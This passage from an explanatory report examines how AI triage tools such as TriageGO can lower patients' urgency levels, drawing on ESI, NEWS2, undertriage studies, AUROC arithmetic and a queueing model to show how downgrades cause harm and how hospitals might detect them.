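# Safety of AI Clinical Triage: How Lowering a Patient's Urgency Causes Harm and How Hospitals Detect It

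## Triage levels, early-warning scores and downgrades

Triage means sorting patients by acuity, or how urgently each needs care. Emergency departments triage patients on arrival because staff often can't treat them as fast as they come in. On hospital wards, nurses do something similar day and night. They measure each inpatient's vital signs (pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and a few others) and decide who needs a doctor soon. Software now helps with both tasks. Some programs suggest a triage level to the nurse, and others monitor electronic records and alert staff when an inpatient seems to be getting worse.

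Such a program can rate a patient as too urgent or not urgent enough. Staff usually catch the first mistake because someone goes to check on the patient. Fewer people check on a patient whose urgency is rated too low or who triggers no alert. That patient waits longer, which does lasting harm in some conditions, and staff may not discover the error until the patient is much sicker.

### Emergency triage and the five ESI levels

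In most US hospitals, a nurse makes the triage decision using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it. The nurse has only the patient's account of the illness, a brief examination and a set of vital signs to work from. Knowt's *Emergency Department Triage* says the nurse has two to three minutes per patient, but it is a set of online study notes and so a weak source.

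The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. Someone who is unresponsive or barely breathing does, and gets level 1. That patient goes straight to a treatment room, where a resuscitation team starts work and monitors vital signs. The nurse next asks whether the patient is at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. A patient on chemotherapy who has a fever, for example, gets level 2. The triage nurse usually alerts the nurse in charge, and staff should find the patient a place quickly, although the association concedes that some level 2 patients have to wait in crowded departments.

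For everybody else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the patient will use before a clinician can decide where the patient goes next. Blood tests, a CT scan and intravenous drugs each count as one type. Two or more types mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. A 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen will need blood tests and a scan, so the patient gets level 3. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat gets level 4, and a person who feels well but has lost an inhaler gets level 5. These patients can generally wait, and some departments use the levels to send patients to a treatment area outside the main department. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, ESI attaches no maximum wait to any level. It also sets no schedule for reassessing waiting patients, so that depends on each department's policy.

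The last question concerns vital signs. In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the patient's level. The association describes a 28-year-old with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. Her symptoms alone would make her a level 3, but her pulse is 120 and her blood pressure is 92/50. She may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, so the nurse should raise her to level 2.

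Her case shows why the choice between levels 2 and 3 matters. Staff look for a bed for her if she is level 2, but she sits in the waiting room if she is level 3. Nurses often misjudge this choice. Studies cited by the Emergency Nurses Association found that their accuracy was 59% for ESI as a whole and about 43% for the high-risk question. Any fair test of triage software has to compare it with nurses' actual accuracy rather than with perfect triage.

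An ESI level describes the patient at the first encounter. If the patient gets worse in the waiting room, the nurse should assign a more urgent level and record why. The association's guidance does not allow nurses to assign a less urgent one, or to change the level at all once a physician has seen the patient. It also describes colleagues who press triage nurses to downgrade patients because the department is full, and calls the practice dangerous.

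### NEWS2: a score that nurses repeat

An early-warning score uses vital signs and other data to estimate the risk that an inpatient will deteriorate. Most British hospitals use NEWS2, set out in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, recommends such scores for all adults in acute hospitals, with observations at least every 12 hours unless a senior clinician decides otherwise.

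The nurse records breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each measurement is given 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from the normal range, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. For example, a patient might have a breathing rate of 22 a minute (2 points), a saturation of 95% (1), a systolic pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 112 (2) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1). These add up to 7, even though no single value is extreme.

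The total NEWS score determines how closely staff watch the patient and who comes. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) lists the thresholds. At 0, nurses repeat the observations at least every 12 hours, and at 1 to 4, at least every 4 to 6 hours. At 5 or 6, the patient needs hourly observations and an urgent assessment by a clinician competent in acute illness. At 7 or more, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. A patient who scores 3 on any single measurement also needs hourly observations and a review by their medical team, even if the total is low.

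NEWS2 differs from an ESI level in two ways that matter for safety. The score can rise or fall throughout the stay, and each score specifies the interval until the next check. If the patient in the example improves overnight and scores 1, the next observations may be six hours away. That interval is usually appropriate, but a low score does not rule out risk. In an audit of 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis (organ damage caused by the body's response to infection), 5.5% of those whose first score was 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5 or 6.

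As a safeguard, the college says a clinician who is worried about a patient should escalate care whatever the score. But a nurse who thinks the score is too high should consult a more senior colleague before anyone relaxes the response.

### Three kinds of tool

ESI and NEWS2 are fixed rules that people wrote, partly from data and partly from clinical opinion. The same inputs to NEWS2 always give the same total. A computer or a nurse with a paper chart can add up the score, and anyone who doubts a low total can trace it to the measurement responsible.

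A statistical model gets its weights from past records. Its developers take thousands of earlier visits with known outcomes, and an algorithm finds the combination of inputs that best separates, for example, patients who went to intensive care from those who did not. The inputs can include age, vital signs, the presenting complaint, previous hospital use and sometimes the nurse's typed notes. The model produces a probability, and somebody must choose one or more cut-offs to turn it into a triage level or an alert.

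The outcome a model is trained to predict matters as much as its inputs. A patient with a severe allergic reaction is level 1 under ESI because they need adrenaline immediately, but they may go home afterwards. A model trained to predict hospital admission could learn to rate the same patient low and still predict admission accurately.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, take in text and produce text. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* lists two studies that show what the input can include. Nedos and colleagues, in Greece, gave models case descriptions drawn from 39,375 patients' records, with age, symptoms, vital signs and state of consciousness, and had them predict an ESI level, a referral and whether the patient would be admitted. Lansiaux and colleagues, in France, combined vital signs with transcripts of the triage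 conversation. A language model can also give a reason for its answer. But unless someone asks it for a probability, it returns a level with no cut-off that the hospital could adjust.

### Downgrades, missed alerts and correct reductions

A downgrade is a recommendation or decision that gives a patient a less urgent level than they had or would otherwise have received. Much of what triage software does falls under the second case. If a nurse was about to enter level 2 and the software suggests level 3, the nurse may enter 3, and the record will not show that the level was lowered.

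A missed alert occurs when a tool fails to flag a patient who is deteriorating. The patient's urgency level doesn't change, but if staff have come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is stable, a missed alert has the same effect as a downgrade, because they next check the patient later than they otherwise would have. Treating the absence of an alert this way is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice against other evidence.

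Neither is the same as a correct reduction in urgency, where the patient needs care less urgently than the earlier level implied. These reductions are useful because overestimated urgency can delay other patients. *Transparent comparisons of Emergency-Department prioritization policies* cites work by Sax and colleagues on a logjam at ESI level 3, where triage had overestimated some patients' severity. Those patients occupied beds and lengthened the stay of all but the sickest. If a hospital forbade its software to suggest a lower level, other patients would wait longer.

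A correct reduction and a harmful downgrade can look identical when the decision is made, since both appear as a lower number on a screen. Whether the change is correct or harmful depends on the patient's actual condition, which staff learn by examining the patient again or from what happens next.

### Why a high AUROC can hide missed patients

Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department and 50 of them are critically ill. A model gives each patient a risk score, and the table sorts the patients into four bands by score. In each row, the last three columns give the result if the hospital sets its cut-off at the bottom of that band and treats everyone above it as urgent.

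| Score band | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Critically ill patients missed | Sensitivity | Other patients rated urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 25 | 30 | 25 | 50% | 30 |
| Second | 15 | 120 | 10 | 80% | 150 |
| Third | 6 | 300 | 4 | 92% | 450 |
| Lowest | 4 | 500 | 0 | 100% | 950 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool identifies. With the cut-off below the second band, the tool identifies 40 of the 50, or 80%. The other 10 are undertriaged, meaning their level is less urgent than their condition warrants. The 150 patients in the last column are overtriaged, which is the opposite error. Lowering the cut-off by one band would identify 6 of the 10 undertriaged patients, but 300 more non-urgent patients would be treated as urgent.

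Most studies report a different number, the AUROC (also called the AUC or c-statistic), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each of the 50 critically ill patients in the table with each of the 950 others gives 47,500 pairs. If a tie within a band counts as half, the critically ill patient scores higher in 41,175 of them, so the AUROC is 41,175 / 47,500, or 0.87.

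The AUROC calculation doesn't use the cut-off, so the result is 0.87 whether the hospital misses 4, 10 or 25 critically ill patients. It is 0.87 even though 4 critically ill patients are among the 500 whom the model ranks lowest.

Real models show the same trade-off between missed patients and false alarms. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model* reports a test of a trauma-triage model on 29,737 patients in the Utrecht region, 920 of them severely injured. The c-statistic was 0.850. At a cut-off that rated half of the less severely injured patients as urgent, sensitivity was 91.3%, and the model missed about 80 of the 920. At a stricter cut-off that rated 35% of the less severely injured as urgent, sensitivity fell to 85.2%, and the model missed about 136.

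A model can also have a higher AUROC than an existing score and still miss as many patients. *Machine learning to improve predictive performance of prehospital early warning scores* compared trained models with existing scores on ambulance data, and all the models had higher AUROCs than NEWS2. The researchers then set the models' cut-offs to match the sensitivity of NEWS2 at 5 and a second score at 3, so the improvement came as fewer false alarms. At those cut-offs, the existing scores missed between 25% and 40% of the patients who died within seven days, and a model matched to them misses the same share.

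### The accuracy evidence in 2026

The most recent large summary, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, October 2026), has this gap. It reviewed 27 studies of digital triage, but only four, all of adult emergency patients, were similar enough to pool. Their average AUROC for predicting critical care or deterioration was 0.874. In each of the four, the model's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage.

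That is decent evidence that trained models can rank patients by risk better than the triage scales do. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025), an earlier and smaller review, found the same pattern in eight studies, most of them retrospective. But the four pooled studies date from 2018 to 2021, and none tested a language model. Their results also varied considerably, and Ashour and colleagues calculate that the AUROC in a new setting could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. They judged only one of the 14 prediction-model studies they assessed to be at low risk of bias, mostly because the others had weaknesses in how they analyzed and validated their models. The only randomized trial in their review concerned telephone triage in general practice.

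Too few studies reported sensitivity at comparable cut-offs for the reviewers to pool it, so they projected it instead. Under their assumptions, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. They present these figures as illustrations, and nobody has observed them in a hospital.

Even if the projection is right, it is a net figure and can hide downgrades. If a tool catches 40 critically ill patients whom nurses would have missed, but lowers the triage level of 15 whom nurses would have caught, the net result is 25 fewer missed cases. To find those 15, a hospital has to compare the tool's level with the nurse's for each patient.

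## How a lower triage level harms patients

Much of the evidence on how a wrong triage level affects patients comes from Kaiser Permanente's 21 emergency departments in northern California. *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.3 million adult visits to those departments between 2016 and 2020. The researchers compared the ESI level nurses assigned at each visit with the care the patient went on to receive. They used this comparison to identify patients whose level was wrong, then measured the delay in their care.

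Seriously ill patients who were given too low a triage level waited 8 minutes longer for care than those triaged correctly, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. Among patients with minor problems, those given too high a level started care 3 minutes later and had visits 42 minutes longer than those triaged correctly. The researchers also studied intensive care admissions and deaths soon after the visit, but their conclusion is about the delays, which they call small.

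Even if the average delay is only 8 minutes, a few patients may wait an extra hour while many aren't delayed at all, and some illnesses do permanent damage in that hour.

### How often nurses undertriage

The group had already written rules for spotting a wrong triage level in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). Five emergency physicians and three nurses sorted treatments into four groups by how critical they are. The top group contains lifesaving measures taken within an hour of arrival, such as a breathing tube, a transfusion or admission to intensive care. The second contains breathing support through a mask, certain urgent drugs, and the same lifesaving measures taken later in the visit. The paper's table labels both groups critical, and the other two cover less critical treatments.

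| Level the nurse assigned | Undertriaged if the patient had | Overtriaged if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | Fewer than two types of resource and no critical treatment |
| 2 | A lifesaving measure within an hour of arrival | Fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | Any critical treatment | Fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | Any listed treatment, a hospital admission, or two or more types of resource | No resources |
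| 5 | Any listed treatment, a hospital admission, or any resource | (not possible) |

An algorithm applied these rules to the electronic records. Pairs of clinicians then checked 200 visits without seeing the algorithm's result, and agreed with it in 96% of cases.

By this measure, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%. The undertriage rate is low mainly because few patients are critically ill. Of the patients who needed a critical treatment, 65.9% were given level 1 or 2, and about a third were given level 3, 4 or 5. This group included level 4 stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs and level 3 patients with septic shock (a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection) who needed a ventilator. The researchers regard about a third of all undertriage as clinically meaningful, which amounts to 57,794 visits in five years, or about 32 a day across the 21 departments.

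Better nursing would not remove all of this. According to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, even perfect use of ESI would have put 59.7% of Kaiser's patients in level 3, where the scale does not separate sicker patients from the rest. The departments used version 4 of ESI, and the current version may do better.

The risk of getting too low a triage level varies with race and medical history. Nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of White patients, and after adjustment the risk was 18.5% higher for Black patients. For Black men it was 41% higher than for White women. Sax, quoted in Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, suspects that the disparities arise partly because ESI leaves so much to the nurse's judgment. The risk was also 30% higher for people who took insulin or a sulfonylurea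 (a type of diabetes pill) and 37% higher for those who had recently been in intensive care. One of the better arguments for using software is that it can read these facts from the record, while a nurse with a few minutes per patient can easily miss them.

Triage is less accurate for children. In Kaiser's figures for more than a million children's visits, reported by MDedge, nurses undertriaged 7.4% and overtriaged 58.5%. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates among 5- to 17-year-olds with mental-health or behavioral problems. Of 74,564 visits to 15 US emergency departments, nurses undertriaged 8.5% and overtriaged 57.1%. The 57.1% figure is probably too high, because ESI guidance puts a child who is a danger to themselves or others in level 2, and the study's data did not include that danger.

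Hoffmann and colleagues also compared groups of children, adjusting for age, hospital, time of arrival and several other factors. The odds of undertriage rather than correct triage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children. These gaps appear only after adjustment. In the raw figures, nurses undertriaged 8.1% of Hispanic, 8.3% of Black and 8.5% of White children. This can happen if, for example, Hispanic children more often go to hospitals where undertriage is rare but are undertriaged more often than White children at the same hospital. The language gap appears in the raw figures too. Nurses undertriaged 10.4% of children who preferred Spanish and 8.3% of those who preferred English, and after adjustment the odds were 31% higher for children who preferred Spanish. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that hospitals use professional interpreters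 too rarely.

### From a lower level to later treatment

The most direct effect of a lower triage level is a longer wait. In the children's study, the median wait for a clinician was 35 minutes at levels 1 and 2 and 42 minutes at level 3. A quarter of the children waited over 66 minutes at levels 1 and 2, and a quarter waited over 95 minutes at level 3. Children at levels 4 and 5 waited slightly less than those at level 3, perhaps because some hospitals see them in a separate area.

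Staff also take fewer measurements from patients at lower triage levels. Nurses can attach a monitor to a patient in a bed, but a patient in the waiting room has only the vital signs from triage until someone measures them again. Dangerously low blood sugar is a common example of what can happen during the wait. In Kaiser's records, about 24,000 patients at level 3 counted as undertriaged because they needed a drug from the second group of critical treatments. In half of these cases the drug was concentrated dextrose, which staff inject to treat dangerously low blood sugar, and more than half of the patients who got it were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea. Sax and colleagues suggest that these patients might have received a meal or a blood sugar check in time if they had been assigned to level 2.

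The triage level can also determine where a patient goes. *Early Rooming Triage* describes a department in which a clerk and an experienced nurse send each walk-in patient to one of three areas, for low, medium or high acuity. If a very sick patient is sent to the low-acuity area, the staff there expect minor problems, and the patient may have to move before treatment can start.

A patient's illness continues while they wait. In sepsis, antibiotics can stop the infection but can't undo the organ damage it has already caused. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) found that, among 49,331 patients in New York State, the odds of dying in hospital rose by 4% for each hour antibiotics were delayed.

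Most strokes happen when a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. A drug can dissolve the clot, but brain cells that have died do not recover. *Time to Treatment With Intravenous Tissue Plasminogen Activator and Outcome From Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Saver, Fonarow and colleagues, 2013) studied 58,353 patients who got the drug. The odds of dying in hospital were 4% lower for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment began.

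In the most urgent type of heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, which keeps dying until a cardiologist reopens the artery with a small balloon. Scar tissue replaces the dead muscle. Rathore, Curtis and colleagues (2009), in *Association of Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality in Patients Admitted to Hospital with ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, estimated from 43,801 US cases that 4.3% of patients die in hospital when they receive the balloon treatment 90 minutes after arrival, and 5.6% when they receive it after 120 minutes.

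A low triage level does not always cause such a delay. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,929 Kaiser patients with one of three dangerous conditions. Among patients with this type of heart attack, the median time to a first electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart tracing that reveals the attack, was under 5 minutes whether they were undertriaged or correctly triaged, and the two groups differed by no more than a minute. Triage nurses in Kaiser's departments follow a protocol for rapid ECGs, so patients don't have to wait their turn for the test.

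Aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, has no such quick test, and only 48% of patients with one reported chest pain on arrival. Undertriaged patients waited 9 minutes longer for a CT order, 18 minutes longer for a drug that reduces the strain on the artery, and 64 minutes longer to leave the department for surgery or other definitive care. Sax and colleagues cite estimates that tears close to the heart kill 0.5% to 2% of patients in each hour after symptoms begin. For bleeding around the brain, the third condition, undertriage delayed the CT order by only 2 minutes but the order for blood pressure drugs by 33 minutes. The 33-minute delay may matter less than it seems, because the evidence that lowering blood pressure helps these patients is limited.

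### Why the delay grows when a department is busy

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why the same triage mistake can delay a patient by a few minutes on a quiet afternoon and by hours on a crowded night. Suppose one doctor treats every patient. Patients arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each is either urgent or non-urgent. The doctor finishes each treatment before starting the next, takes urgent patients first, and otherwise goes by order of arrival. No patient leaves before being treated or is reclassified.

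Let *a* be the share of the doctor's time that urgent patients take up and *b* the share that non-urgent patients take up. Together they give the utilisation, *u* = *a* + *b*. Let *R* be the average time a new arrival waits for the doctor to finish the treatment in progress. An urgent patient's average wait, *H*, consists of *R* plus the time needed to treat the urgent patients already in line, which works out at *aH*:

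*H* = *R* + *aH*

A non-urgent patient's average wait, *L*, includes both of those. It also includes the non-urgent patients already in line (*bL*) and the urgent patients who arrive later and go ahead (*aL*):

*L* = *R* + *aH* + *bL* + *aL*

The first two terms on the right equal *H*, and the last two equal *uL*. So *L* = *H* + *uL*, which gives *L* = *H* / (1 − *u*). Non-urgent patients wait ten times as long as urgent ones at 90% utilisation, and twenty times as long at 95%.

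To turn the ratio into minutes, suppose treatments average 10 minutes, their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and urgent patients take up 30% of the doctor's time.

| Utilisation | Urgent patient's average wait | Non-urgent patient's average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 90% | 13 minutes | 129 minutes |
| 95% | 14 minutes | 271 minutes |

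Crowding barely lengthens the wait for urgent patients, because less urgent patients do almost all of the extra waiting. An urgent patient whom the nurse has wrongly classed as less urgent waits with that group. At 90% utilisation, this mistake adds nearly two hours to the patient's wait on average.

Kaiser's average of 8 minutes is far less than that. Real departments have many doctors, who interrupt other work when a patient collapses. Nurses bring people forward if they look ill, and some tests start in the waiting room. Adding doctors to the model would also shorten both waits, but the ratio between them would not change if utilisation stayed the same and both classes had the same exponential distribution of treatment times. The model is therefore a poor guide to how many minutes a patient will lose. It does explain why the loss rises so steeply as a department fills up, and why a five-year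 average across quiet and crowded hours could hide much longer delays in the crowded ones.

### How much of the harm comes from the level itself

All the Kaiser results are associations. Triage levels were not randomly assigned, and undertriaged patients differ from correctly triaged ones. In the 2026 study, undertriaged patients had more chronic illness, took more high-risk drugs and had used more health care recently. Some conditions are also harder to recognize. The triage nurse and then the doctor can both miss an aortic dissection that causes no chest pain, in which case the scan would come late whatever the triage level. The analyses adjusted for recorded differences such as vital signs and the main complaint, but much of what makes a patient hard to diagnose is never recorded.

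The definition of undertriage is also a problem because it depends on what happens after triage. If a patient's blood sugar was normal at triage but fell during a three-hour wait, the visit counts as undertriage even though the nurse may have chosen a reasonable level. The definition also makes undertriage look safer than it is. Under the 2023 rules, a level 2 patient who gets a breathing tube after 40 minutes counts as undertriaged, but one who gets it after 90 minutes counts as correctly triaged. Because fast treatment can put a patient in the undertriaged group, the figures may understate the true delay.

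Evidence on deaths is thinner, and some of the most direct comes from trauma patients triaged by ambulance crews. *Right patient to the right place* matched undertriaged patients with correctly triaged ones on injury severity and demographic factors, and found that 20% of the undertriaged patients died in hospital, compared with 13% of the correctly triaged. Some chronic illnesses were still linked to undertriage after the matching, and they may account for part of the difference.

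*Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* did not show that undertriage affected children's recovery or length of stay, although nearly one in four had been undertriaged. This is weak reassurance because the study included only children who reached the center, so it missed any who died on the way or stayed at another hospital. The Kaiser study of dissections and heart attacks would also have missed any patient who died before being diagnosed.

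Good evidence shows that undertriage delays care for some conditions, and that delay kills patients with several of them. How many deaths undertriage itself causes is still unknown. Randomly giving sick patients lower triage levels to find out would be unethical. Researchers can partly make up for this by studying a change of triage software that shifts many patients at once, as happened when the program TriageGO moved patients to lower levels.

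### Why undertriage is harder to correct than overtriage

Undertriage delays the examination that would reveal it, whereas overtriage is soon corrected because the patient is examined early. Until a clinician sees an undertriaged patient, the error is caught only if someone rechecks the patient in the waiting room or the patient becomes visibly worse.

Some undertriaged patients leave without seeing a clinician. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that a child at risk of suicide may leave before being seen. Their study and the 2023 Kaiser study both excluded patients who left without being seen, so their published undertriage rates omit the patients for whom the mistake may have had the worst consequences.

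For these reasons, many clinicians would rather overtriage than undertriage. The objection is that overtriage also delays sick patients by filling beds and taking up staff. Kaiser's nurses overtriaged nearly nine patients for every one they undertriaged, and the overtriaged patients with minor problems stayed 42 minutes longer than they otherwise might have. In a Kaiser Permanente statement, Sax says that overtriaging mild illness adds to crowding and waiting times. Her group also concedes that protecting every patient with a possible dissection or brain hemorrhage from undertriage would overwhelm emergency departments.

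The queueing model gives a rough estimate of how much urgent patients are delayed when others are wrongly rated urgent. At 90% utilisation, suppose the nurse wrongly moves one patient in 18 up to the urgent class, raising that class's share of the doctor's time from 30% to 35%. The average urgent wait then rises by about a minute, which is worthwhile if it saves even a few urgent patients from a two-hour wait. If the urgent class grows to take up 60% of the doctor's time, the average urgent wait rises from 13 minutes to 22 or 23. If the nurse rates everyone urgent, every patient waits 90 minutes on average, the same as with no triage.

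## TriageGO: software that moved patients to lower levels

TriageGO is a program that recommends a triage level to emergency nurses. After hospitals introduced it, they gave far more patients level 4 or 5, the two least urgent levels. This comes close to an experiment that researchers could not ethically run, in which they would deliberately lower patients' urgency to see whether it caused harm.

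Researchers at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore developed TriageGO, which was first called HopScore and then e-triage. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022), Scott Levin, one of the developers, co-founded a company based on it, and the diagnostics firm Beckman Coulter later bought the company. A sister company of Beckman Coulter now markets the software. Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025) says that it is available only to US hospitals and that Yale New Haven Health, where the main study took place, has used it since 2021.

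### From triage data to a recommended level

The nurse asks about the complaint, takes the vital signs and types both into the electronic record, as usual. TriageGO then reads the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint, active medical problems and five vital signs (pulse, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure).

It uses these to estimate the probability of three outcomes, which *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) defines. Critical care means that the patient dies in hospital or goes to intensive care. Emergency surgery means any operation within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next. The third outcome is admission to hospital for any reason.

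The estimates come from a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their oxygen saturation is low, whether they are over 70, and whether they arrived by ambulance. Each path through the tree ends at a group of past patients, and the tree's estimate is the share of that group who had a given outcome, such as going to intensive care. An algorithm builds each tree from a different random sample of past visits and chooses each question from a random selection of inputs, so the trees have different errors. Averaging their estimates cancels out some of these errors. In an early test on 172,726 past visits, the AUROCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.92.

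The developers build a separate model for each hospital because the same fact can mean different things in different places. In *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017), Levin gives the example of arrival by ambulance. At a suburban hospital it usually means the patient is quite sick, but at Johns Hopkins Hospital some people call an ambulance because they need a ride and a meal.

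The program then turns the probabilities into a level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, it chooses level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. Beckman Coulter treats the thresholds as a trade secret, so an outside clinician can't find out how high a patient's risk of critical care can be while the program still recommends level 4.

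Under this rule, TriageGO separates levels 3, 4 and 5 by the chance of admission, whereas ESI separates them by the number of resources a patient will need. A young patient with a headache who needs blood tests and a scan is level 3 under ESI, but TriageGO may recommend level 4 because the patient will probably go home. Some of the movement to lower levels therefore comes from the change in definition, not from a mistake by the nurse or the program.

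The rule also has the same weakness as other models trained on admissions. A patient with a severe allergic reaction or dangerously low blood sugar can have a low probability of all three outcomes, so the nurse has to notice the danger and choose a more urgent level.

TriageGO's recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. If the average patient has a 5% chance of needing critical care and this patient has a 12% chance, the method might assign 4 of the 7 extra percentage points to low oxygen saturation, 2 to age and 1 to arrival by ambulance. Each input's share is the change in the prediction when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

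An explanation of this kind can include only the program's input data, and the program can't see the patient. Sophia Henry, the triage coordinator at Johns Hopkins, said in the 2017 article that the computer might rate a patient "a rock-solid 4" when the nurse can see that the patient is sicker. The nurse can then override the recommendation and record why, and the developers use those reasons to revise the program. At that time, nurses overrode 15% of recommendations.

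### Lower levels as a design goal

The developers meant to lower many patients' levels. Levin told Johns Hopkins Medicine that the program lets nurses confidently identify more low-risk patients, who can then leave sooner. Beckman Coulter advertises the increase in level 4 and 5 patients in the title of a 2023 white paper, *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED by Assigning 56% More Patients*. One of the paper's charts compares the old distribution of patients across the five levels with a "targeted" one, which suggests that the company chose its thresholds partly to put a desired share of patients in each level.

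There was a good reason to move some patients to less urgent levels. Nurses at Johns Hopkins had been putting nearly 70% of patients in level 3, which included both people who would need intensive care and people who would go home within two hours. Level 3 patients often wait longest, since they need a bed but get no priority for one. At level 4, a patient can go to a fast-track area and see a clinician without needing a bed. After a year with TriageGO, level 3 had shrunk to about half of all patients, and level 5 had grown from under 1% to almost 10%.

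A move from level 3 to level 4 may thus shorten a patient's wait. If the move is wrong, the danger is mostly that the patient goes to fast track, where staff aim to send people home quickly. A headache that looks minor is occasionally caused by bleeding around the brain, and fast-track staff could discharge that patient too soon.

In ACEP Now, Levin and his co-developer Jeremiah Hinson write that Johns Hopkins increased its use of levels 4 and 5 without increasing the risk to those patients. The early test on past records can't confirm this. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had the program put the same share of patients in each level as the nurses had, but hospitals then used it with a larger share in the lowest levels. The test is good evidence that the program can find sick patients in level 3. It identified 14,326 level 3 patients as belonging in a higher level, and 6.2% of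 them needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of level 3 patients generally.

AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the early work, describes more modest benefits than the white paper does. Its *HopScore* reports that doctors at Johns Hopkins decided 58 minutes sooner whether to admit a patient, and that patients saw a clinician 10 minutes sooner. The time from arrival to discharge did not change, whereas the white paper promises faster discharges for low-risk patients.

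### Before and after at three Yale departments

The largest study of TriageGO is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura, Hinson and colleagues, 2025), published in *NEJM AI*. It covers 174,648 visits to three Yale New Haven emergency departments in the 180 days before and the 180 days after each one introduced the program. The table's fourth column shows how many patients each group would have had in the second period if its share of patients had stayed the same.

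| Level | Visits before | Visits after | Expected after at the old shares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (high acuity) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) | 24,909 | −2,188 |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) | 44,527 | −8,304 |
| 4 and 5 (low acuity) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) | 21,808 | +10,492 |

About 10,500 more visits than expected ended up at level 4 or 5, which is 58 a day across the three departments. These are net figures, so if TriageGO raised the urgency of some patients and lowered that of others, the number it lowered is larger.

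The strongest result in TriageGO's favor is on the study's main measure, the share of patients who went on to need critical care and whom nurses had given level 1 or 2. That share rose from 78.8% before TriageGO to 83.1% afterwards. Nurses gave level 1 or 2 to a smaller share of all patients over the same period, so the improvement did not come from rating more people as urgent.

Patients who needed emergency surgery showed no such gain. The share placed at level 1 or 2 went from 41.2% to 39.2%, a change that could be due to chance. In 2017, Levin had given a young patient with possible appendicitis as an example of someone the program would move up from level 3 to level 2. If the program moved such patients up at Yale, it did not do so often enough to raise the share for emergency surgery patients overall.

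Both percentages count how many sick patients were at level 1 or 2, so they measure little of TriageGO's main effect, which was to move patients mostly from level 3 to levels 4 and 5. If a nurse working alone would have put a critically ill patient in level 3 but chooses level 4 on the program's advice, the patient counts as missed either way. The percentage stays the same even though the patient is now in the fast-track area.

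### What a 4% admission rate can hide

In the study, fewer than 4% of low-acuity patients needed admission to hospital, even after the group grew from 19,934 to 32,300. That limit allows up to about 800 admissions in the first period and 1,290 in the second. If the share of patients assigned to low-acuity levels had stayed the same, the second figure would have been about 870. Extra visits therefore explain only about 70 of the increase, and the change in levels accounts for the other 420.

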